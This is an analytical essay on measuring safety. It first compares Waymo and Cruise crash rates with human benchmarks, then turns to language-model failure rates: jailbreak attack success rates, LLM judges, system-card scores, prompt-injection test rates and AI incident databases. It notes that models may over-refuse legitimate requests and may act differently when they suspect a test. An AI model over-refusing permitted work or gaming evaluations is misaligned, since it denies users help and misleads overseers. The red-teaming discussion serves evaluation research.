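Robotaxis do the same work as taxis, at the same hours and on the same streets, so professional drivers are in some ways a better comparison than the general public. San Francisco has two such benchmarks. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used crashes that Uber reported to California's utilities commission. Researchers at the University of Michigan used a fleet of sensor-equipped cars that people drove 5.6 million miles, mostly for ride-hailing.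 The table compares Waymo's early record in the city with both benchmarks and with the corrected police data, counting minor crashes as well as serious ones.

| Human benchmark in San Francisco | Humans, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police data, corrected for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher |
| Uber drivers' reported crashes | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9% lower |
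| Ride-hail cars with sensors | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |

Waymo's rate varies because the first row leaves out its parked cars and the second covers a shorter period. This variation is small compared with the sixfold range in the human figures.

The top and bottom rows probably err in opposite directions. The sensor study counted some kerb strikes and road departures that did no damage, which Waymo would not have to report, so it exaggerates Waymo's advantage. The police data lack many of the city's minor crashes, so they make Waymo look worse than it should. The Uber figure falls between them, but it is unclear what drivers had to report. Kusano and colleagues reasonably concluded that the evidence on minor crashes was inconclusive. They also removed contacts in which both vehicles changed speed by less than 1 mile an hour, about half of Waymo's total. Waymo's rate then went from 57% above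 the human rate to 24% below it, although they could not remove equally light contacts from the human figure.

Cruise reported 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in its first million driverless miles, using the sensor study as its benchmark. Chen and Shladover found 58.6 crashes per million miles in Cruise's driverless pilot and 63.9 in its later service, about four times the rate for Uber drivers. The choice of benchmark favored Cruise but explains only part of this contradiction, because Cruise's claim implies that its own cars crashed about 23 times per million miles, less than half the rate Chen and Shladover found.

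Counts of insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to count third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the party responsible for damage or injury. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers in the same zip codes, and no injury claims. According to Jang, the second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This small difference is good evidence that Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer vehicles.

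A liability claim is a much narrower event than a crash. Claims leave out crashes in which another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and such crashes are a large part of Waymo's record. Claims are therefore a good measure of how often the software causes harm to others, but they can't measure how often passengers will be in a crash. Outsiders also can't repeat the claims analysis, as they can with police and federal data.

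### The IIHS study of July 2026

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. They read the federal reports and removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

The study began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. Another 239 were excluded because they did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a human was driving. One of the excluded reports described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Two more incidents were dropped because their narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

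For each crash, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or well-known brand name on it. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They classified 80 crashes as reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. Only 7% of reversing crashes were classified as reportable or "maybe", compared with 72% of side-on collisions.

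Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate, so the comparison with humans covers only Waymo. It had 64 driverless crashes that were at least possibly reportable, over 49.96 million miles. For the human rate, Teoh and colleagues took police-reported crashes from the same years and urban areas in California, Arizona and Texas, and divided them by federal mileage estimates. They excluded freeways from both the crash counts and the mileage. Human drivers had about 901,500 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

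Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), or 68% fewer crashes per mile. The table below gives the results by city, with intervals in the last column that treat Waymo's crashes as Poisson counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
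| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0.13 to 3.7 |

The Austin result gives almost no information about safety there. Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The data are compatible with a Waymo crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The IIHS press release gives the excess as 4%, but the difference is due to rounding. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers.

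Waymo's 35% lower crash rate in San Francisco depends heavily on the area used for the human benchmark. The federal mileage data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself. The human rate is 2.40 crashes per million miles for the urban area, but 5.86 in the county-only benchmark from Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than the county benchmark. That benchmark is a closer match for where Waymo drove, but the two also differ in year, vehicle types and mileage source, so geography may not account for the whole gap.

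In Phoenix, the number of human crash involvements hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 because the official mileage estimate fell by 18%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage, but they found that such shifts did not alter their conclusions.

The overall result also combines cities in different proportions, since more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix but less than half of the human miles were. Applying the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities changes the reduction from 68% to 67%, and matching the mix of both cities and years changes it to 69%. Standardization has much less effect here than on Tesla's headline figures.

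The gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers varied widely by crash type. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only three. Waymo's later figures, over five times the distance, include 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

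### Three counts from the same 50 million miles

Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in driverless operation during the study, after exclusions. Teoh and colleagues judged 25 of them clearly reportable to the police, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. The mileage (49.96 million miles) and the human rate (4.06) stay the same, so the result of the comparison depends on which crashes are counted.

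| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Clearly or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Chance can't explain the disagreement, because the interval for the first rate ratio (1.65 to 2.03) lies far above the intervals for the other two.

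The first comparison is invalid because it defines a crash differently for the two groups. Waymo's count includes minor contacts, while a human driver's crash enters the data only if someone reported it to the police and an officer filed a report. A human driver who scrapes a bumper while parking and drives home without reporting it adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Kusano and colleagues found this mistake in a 2024 paper by Cummings, which concluded that Waymo crashed four times as often as human drivers by comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with a national rate of police-reported ones.

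The comparison based on 25 crashes errs in the other direction, making Waymo's record look too good, because it excludes all of Waymo's borderline crashes while the police data include the ones that human drivers reported. Counting all 39 borderline crashes as reportable is more cautious, since some human drivers would not have reported similar crashes. If people report about half of such crashes, Waymo's count would be between 44 and 45, and its rate would be 78% below the human rate.

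### Why one fleet is 68%, 82% and 95% safer

Waymo's safety page covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports reductions of 82% for injury crashes and 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death. The table lists these figures beside those from IIHS, which end in December 2024.

| Event | Data to | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
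|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | December 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Injury crash | December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Injury crash | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the fleet's own vehicle | June 2026 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

IIHS and Waymo find almost the same reduction when both count injury crashes. The 68% figure is lower because it also includes crashes that damaged only property, in which Waymo's advantage is smaller (63%). The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% or 95%, depending on which vehicle's airbag must deploy. Tesla's definition of a major collision, which requires a restraint in its own car to deploy, resembles the definition that gives 95%.

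The agreement on injuries is partly luck, because the driverless and human rates are both about 2.5 times as high on Waymo's page as in the IIHS study. For driverless cars, Waymo counts every alleged injury, while IIHS kept only injuries in crashes that a person would probably have reported. Waymo also adjusts the human rate upwards. In San Francisco, the human rate for injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 on Waymo's page. Most of that gap comes from using the county instead of the urban area, which multiplies the rate by about 3.1. Correcting for unreported injuries multiplies it by another 1.5, and the remaining 15% increase probably reflects the weighting towards busier districts. If Waymo had raised the human rate without also counting minor injuries in its own crashes, it would have greatly overstated its reduction in injuries.

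Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for more severe crashes because the crashes it still has are mostly milder kinds. Of its roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, only 48% below the number expected for human drivers. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. High-speed side impacts injure people badly, so avoiding them reduces serious injuries more than it reduces crashes overall.

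The 95% reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that confirming even a 90% reduction in fatal crashes would take about 340 million miles. Their county benchmarks imply that human drivers would have been in about seven fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

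Waymo's reported crash reductions have changed little between updates. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92% for serious injuries, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for all injuries. At about 220 million, Waymo (2026) reported 94%, 82% and 82%. Because each update includes all the earlier miles, these figures summarize the fleet's history well but could hide the effects of a bad software release. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

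Units can also change between the data and the announcement. Waymo's safety page reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In a post about the same data, Waymo (2026) wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The number of people could well be higher, since an injury crash hurts at least one person. But "at least" is unjustified because 841 is a central estimate. Random variation in Waymo's own crash count gives a range of roughly 810 to 870, before accounting for uncertainty about the human rate.

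### Empty cars and extra miles

Empty cars lower the injury figures in the IIHS comparison, as they did in Jang's. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Six of those 31 (19%) involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 (45%) with someone in the Waymo.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they still explain some of it. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, the IIHS study would have included about 39% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been 74% instead of 81%. The 68% figure depends less on injuries because most of the crashes behind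 it damaged only property.

Whether to make this correction depends on the purpose. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver has reason to make it, because the passenger's own car won't be empty. A city concerned with total injuries has less reason to, because an empty car puts fewer people at risk. Teoh and colleagues add that this benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis increase traffic. By Waymo's figures, a mile driven by its cars has about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, so total injury crashes would rise only if fewer than about 18% of Waymo's miles replaced human-driven ones.

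### Streets, weather and speed

Neither benchmark fully matches the streets Waymo drove on. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Another 20% of human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes. The speed limit was missing for about a quarter of the human crashes. As with Tesla's early reports, nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to turn these shares into rates.

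A deliberately harsh test of how much this could matter is to remove every human crash on roads with a known speed limit of 45 mph or more, but keep the miles driven there. This lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 2.54, and Waymo's rate would still be 50% lower than that. The test can't show how streets with a 25 mph limit compare with those with a 35 mph limit. Crashes are probably milder on slower streets, which favours Waymo, but dense districts tend to have more crashes. Waymo's weighting by district accounts for density better than the IIHS method does.

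Other conditions matter less or may put Waymo at a disadvantage. Its early service avoided heavy rain and thick fog, but only 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads, so excluding them would barely change the comparison. Darkness accounted for 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human ones. If that reflects more driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

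### Judgement in the coding

The IIHS result depends on three people's judgements of what a reasonable person would report. Companies had redacted part of nearly every narrative, and phrases such as "minor damage" are vague. The researchers checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal files, such as an open police investigation. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of those they had marked "maybe" and 68% of those they had judged reportable.

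The pattern supports the coding. Teoh and colleagues also take it as a sign that their count was conservative, but their own percentages suggest otherwise. By those percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers kept. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and Waymo's rate is 59% below the human rate. That is close to the 55% in the 2023 Waymo study, which also relied on police involvement. The gap could be larger than 59%, because police may attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore between two private cars.

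Coding errors could plausibly move the result by ten percentage points, but they could hardly reverse it. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's count would match that only if the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed.

### Mileage from the company

Every Waymo crash rate uses mileage supplied by Waymo as its denominator. The company also employed everyone who wrote the 7.1-million-mile study, and Teoh and Kidd have written a methods checklist with several Waymo researchers. The crash counts are more independent, because federal law requires the reports and NHTSA can act against companies that omit crashes. Waymo publishes the report numbers, its mileage by district and the human data, so anyone can repeat the calculation, but doing so doesn't verify the mileage.

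At the human rate, 64 crashes correspond to 15.8 million miles, so Waymo would have had to overstate its 50 million miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. A smaller overstatement would still affect finer comparisons, such as those between cities or years. California's new monthly mileage reports should allow a partial check of Waymo's figures.

### Drunk and distracted drivers in the average

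Goodall's objection that averages include drunk and distracted drivers applies to these benchmarks too. Teoh and colleagues accept that a below-average crash rate doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, because drunk or distracted people would have driven some of the trips it replaces. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

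Both positions are reasonable, and an invented example shows how their results can differ. Suppose bad driving of this kind makes up a tenth of human miles and causes half of human crashes. The remaining drivers would have 2.26 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 43% below theirs instead of 68% below the average. If bad driving caused about 72% of human crashes in the same share of miles, Waymo's rate would equal that of the remaining drivers. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi should therefore expect a smaller reduction in crash risk than the published percentages.

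## Failure rates for language models and AI incident counts, 2025 to 2026

Most road-safety researchers measure exposure in miles, though they disagree about which miles to count. Language models have no standard unit of exposure. A company can divide the same number of failures by users, conversations, messages, attempted attacks or test scenarios, and each choice gives a different rate.

Suppose that in one week two chatbots each have 1,000 users, 5,000 conversations and 100,000 replies, ten of them dangerous. Chatbot A gives all ten to one user in a single conversation, while chatbot B gives one each to ten users.

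| Share with a dangerous reply | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Users | 0.1% | 1% |

The chatbots are equally safe per reply, but A is ten times safer per user. B puts more people at risk, but A may still do more harm, because ten dangerous replies in a row could affect someone much more than one would. Similarly, a simulated task can have a low average cost but include a few terrible episodes.

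### Shares of users and shares of messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. It gave each estimate in two units.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
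| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The share of users is higher because one message is enough to include a user, while all of that user's other messages, about recipes or homework, still add to the total number of messages. The two shares are related as follows:

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user)

Based on the figures, a user flagged for psychosis or mania sends about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a flagged user would send about five that showed signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is rough because a published share of 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding.

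The figures for suicide also use two event definitions. The share of users counts those whose conversations include explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, but the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. With one definition for both, the ratio of the user share to the message share would be higher than 3.

The time window also affects the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent. The weekly share is 0.15%, but the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. City AM's *ChatGPT* converted the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. It also described the 0.15% as people with "routine" suicidal thoughts, although a weekly figure can't show whether anyone's thoughts are routine.

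Detection errors can greatly distort such small percentages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages show real signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other messages, or about 1,000. Unless the analyst corrected for these errors, the reported share would be 0.019%, nearly twice the true share.

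Counting single messages can also miss a crisis. In a 2026 post on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be spread across several messages that each seem ordinary. In such cases, the conversation is a better unit than the message, and a user's whole history may be better still.

### Users in distress and bad responses

OpenAI's percentages describe users in distress, not mistakes by ChatGPT. A failure rate would require the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. For real conversations, OpenAI published only how far that share fell after an update to its GPT-5 model. It did publish absolute scores for deliberately difficult tests, and the table converts those scores into failure rates.

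| Area | Undesired responses in hard tests | Reduction in hard tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

heise's *ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5 had responded as desired in only 27% of real conversations about psychosis or mania before the update and should now do so in 92%. These are the test scores, and OpenAI had warned that its test error rates don't represent average traffic. If they did, undesired responses in real traffic would have fallen by 89%, not 65%.

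OpenAI's choice of test cases may also exaggerate the improvement, because it selected conversations that were likely to draw undesired responses. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of all conversations, but mostly different ones. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 95%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI has not said that it selected cases this narrowly, but any selection based on an old model's failures has some of this effect.

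Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found smaller reductions in undesired responses, of 39% to 52%. This doesn't contradict the larger figures, which were measured against a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses, so whether a response counts as undesired is partly a matter of opinion.

### Attack success rates and the number of tries

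Researchers also test how models respond to deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts or attempts that a judge says drew a prohibited answer. The rate depends on which prompts the researchers use, how many tries they allow and who judges the answers.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 0.1% chance per attempt becomes 9.5% over 100 attempts.

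| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are often not independent. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every harmful request has a 0.1% chance of success on each try. It could also mean that one request in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case the share of requests that succeed stays at 0.1% no matter how many times each is tried. Readers therefore can't convert a single-try rate into a 100-try rate without results for each request.

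*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that tested two attack methods on Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The two rates weren't comparable, because the study generated 392 responses per request for its own method and used the most promising one, but generated only one response per request for the rival. If responses were independent and every request were equally difficult, a 0.56% chance of success per response would be enough to produce the score of 0.89.

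Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. The new drug might still be better, but those figures can't show it.

Researchers asked a Llama 2 model the same 160 unaltered questions 50 times each, without any attack method, and got at least one prohibited answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model with roughly 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but the results suggest that much of the 88% could have come from the number of tries.

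Whether to report the single-try or the many-try rate depends on the threat. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may care most about the first few tries. Nobody can limit the number of tries on a model that people can download and run privately, so the rate over thousands of tries is more relevant there.

### Which prompts count as harmful

The prompts in a test are supposed to be requests that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the earlier study's 160 questions, which were written to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first try, without any attack. In a few categories, such as adult content, they answered between 80% and 94%.

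These models look very unsafe partly because the test includes questions they are allowed to answer. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, and another asks about the subscription model of adult websites. Answering either would be allowed under any reasonable reading of the policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten questions about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and clearly would not in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for this category and treated them as a sign of weak safeguards.

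Harmless prompts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 80 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones mislabelled as harmful. Model X answers 5 of the dangerous requests and all of the harmless ones, for an attack success rate of 25%. Model Y answers 15 of the dangerous requests but only 5 of the harmless ones, for a rate of 20%. Y appears safer, although it answered three times as many dangerous requests and was less useful.

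### Who judges success

Because a large test can produce thousands of responses, researchers usually have another language model judge them. The judge's mistakes affect the result in a predictable way:

expected success rate = a × (share of harmful answers caught) + (1 − a) × (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, meaning that half of their answers are harmful, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second system it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

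Wrongly flagged answers distort measured failure rates more as models become safer. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a measured rate of 5.9%. A model that gives them 0.1% of the time has a measured rate of 5.1%, so it looks only slightly better despite being ten times safer. Repeated tries make the distortion worse. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 1,000 answers, even if the model never gives a harmful one.

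*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against people. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. They kept only responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (One sentence attaches the percentages to the opposite groups, but the paper also says that harmless labels were the most common.)

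The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The title overstates how bad the judges are in ordinary use. Most responses to attacks are plain refusals, which judges usually recognize, and the sample left out nearly all of these. If a judge correctly classified 9,000 plain refusals and guessed on 1,000 harder cases, getting half of them right, its overall accuracy would be 95%. But the attack success rate depends mainly on the harder cases, so the finding is still a serious problem for anyone comparing these rates.

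The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer.

This correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed and can overcorrect when a request has several flagged responses. If each flagged response has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. The paper sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success.

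It also includes a test set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Scores on these requests would be more reliable but less informative about subtle harms such as propaganda, which judges may find harder to recognize.

Even the human labels depend on an event definition. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A government worried about working weapons might count far fewer of the same responses as harmful, while a company checking whether its model follows its rules would probably prefer the broader definition.

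### Similar-sounding rates in system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both use theirs to report how often their models respond safely to harmful requests, but the two companies measure different things.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | not_unsafe | Harmless response rate |
| What counts as a pass | Output that OpenAI's policy does not prohibit | A harmless response to a request that breaks the rules |
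| Test requests | Hard examples based on real use, chosen where earlier models fell short | Harmful requests in set categories, which have changed between cards |
| Length of conversation | Mostly several turns | One turn, with separate tests over several turns |

OpenAI changed its test set because the old one had become too easy. In the 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported a score of 1.000 in six of the standard set's eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. It then introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, and warned in the GPT-5 system card that scores on it would be lower by design. Anyone who compared an old score on the standard set with a new score on the harder one would see an apparent decline in safety caused by the change of test.

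The word "production" in the set's name is easy to misunderstand. In the GPT-5.6 card of June 2026, OpenAI describes the set as representative of challenging examples from real use, and repeats that its error rates don't represent average traffic. A separate section of the card simulates deployment to forecast changes in prohibited content, and this forecast is closer to what a user would want to know.

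According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was therefore about 2.2%, nearly three times the 0.8% for Opus 4.6. Since its earlier cards, Anthropic had added a category for illegal drugs, split one category and merged two others. If an overall score is an average over categories, such revisions can change the score even when the model stays the same. Comparing two models within one card avoids this problem if Anthropic tested both on the same requests.

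Comparing Anthropic's 97.84% with OpenAI's 1.000 would not show which company's model is safer, because the companies wrote different policies, chose different requests and graded the answers separately. A company's scores for its older models can also change. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.2 card that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

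A model's failure rate can also differ from that of the product people use. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On claude.ai, its chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the model receives before the user's first message) improved the results. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly said that system prompt updates had largely dealt with several weaknesses. Another company's app that uses the model may not include those instructions.

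A model can also easily achieve a low failure rate by refusing too much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in some coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in refusing malicious requests and in accepting legitimate ones. Improvement on both measures is better evidence of progress than a fall in harmful answers alone, because a model that refused everything would give no harmful answers.

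Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so failure rates from tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Prompt injection in system cards

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files or sending emails. In a prompt injection, someone gives a model instructions meant to override those it should follow. The injection is indirect if the instructions are in material the agent reads while working. OpenAI's tests of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, have produced very different failure rates.

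| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Connectors, June 2026 | 0% |
| Function calls, June 2026 | 9.0% |
| Direct attacks by an automated attacker, August 2026 | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks, average, August 2026 | 3.77% |

The security company NeuralTrust reported the June figures as robustness scores of 1.000 and 0.910. The August figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Connectors link the model to outside services, while function calls let it run a developer's own tools. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.05% figure, but the 3.77% figure is more relevant to a developer whose agent reads strangers' emails.

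Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, gives a figure of 0.41% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tests, with 200 attempts per scenario. This isn't directly comparable with Sol's 3.77%, which is about nine times as high, because the attackers, tasks and number of attempts all differ.

The 0.41% figure is also ambiguous without a unit. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 0.002%. The per-attempt rates under these two readings differ by up to a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold improvement over Claude Opus 4.8's 2.09%.

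An outside benchmark that gives every model the same attacks, number of attempts and judge is a better basis for comparing companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one such benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, but that result covers only the attacks in the benchmark.

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach in use. That probability also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack. If one document in 100,000 contained hidden instructions and 3.77% of those worked, there would be about 0.4 successful attacks per million documents. If attackers targeted one company and planted instructions in one document in 100, there would be 377 per million.

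### What incident databases count

Incident databases record harm from AI systems in use. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

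Part of the difference comes from how each database groups news stories. The OECD monitor groups articles about an event within a four-day window, so it may record a story about a lawsuit or anniversary months later as a new incident. It also includes general articles about a type of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

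| Count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| US entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual OECD cases without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

The number of incidents rose threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least five-thousandfold, depending on the row. Two entries caused almost all of the largest increase, and one of them was about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal intent. The database's estimated harm therefore rose so much partly because OpenAI published that figure, and ChatGPT would have looked safer by this measure if the company had kept it private.

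### Self-driving incidents per mile

Self-driving cars offer a test of how well AI incident databases track events, because companies must also report collisions to regulators. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts from 2019 onwards with mandatory collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

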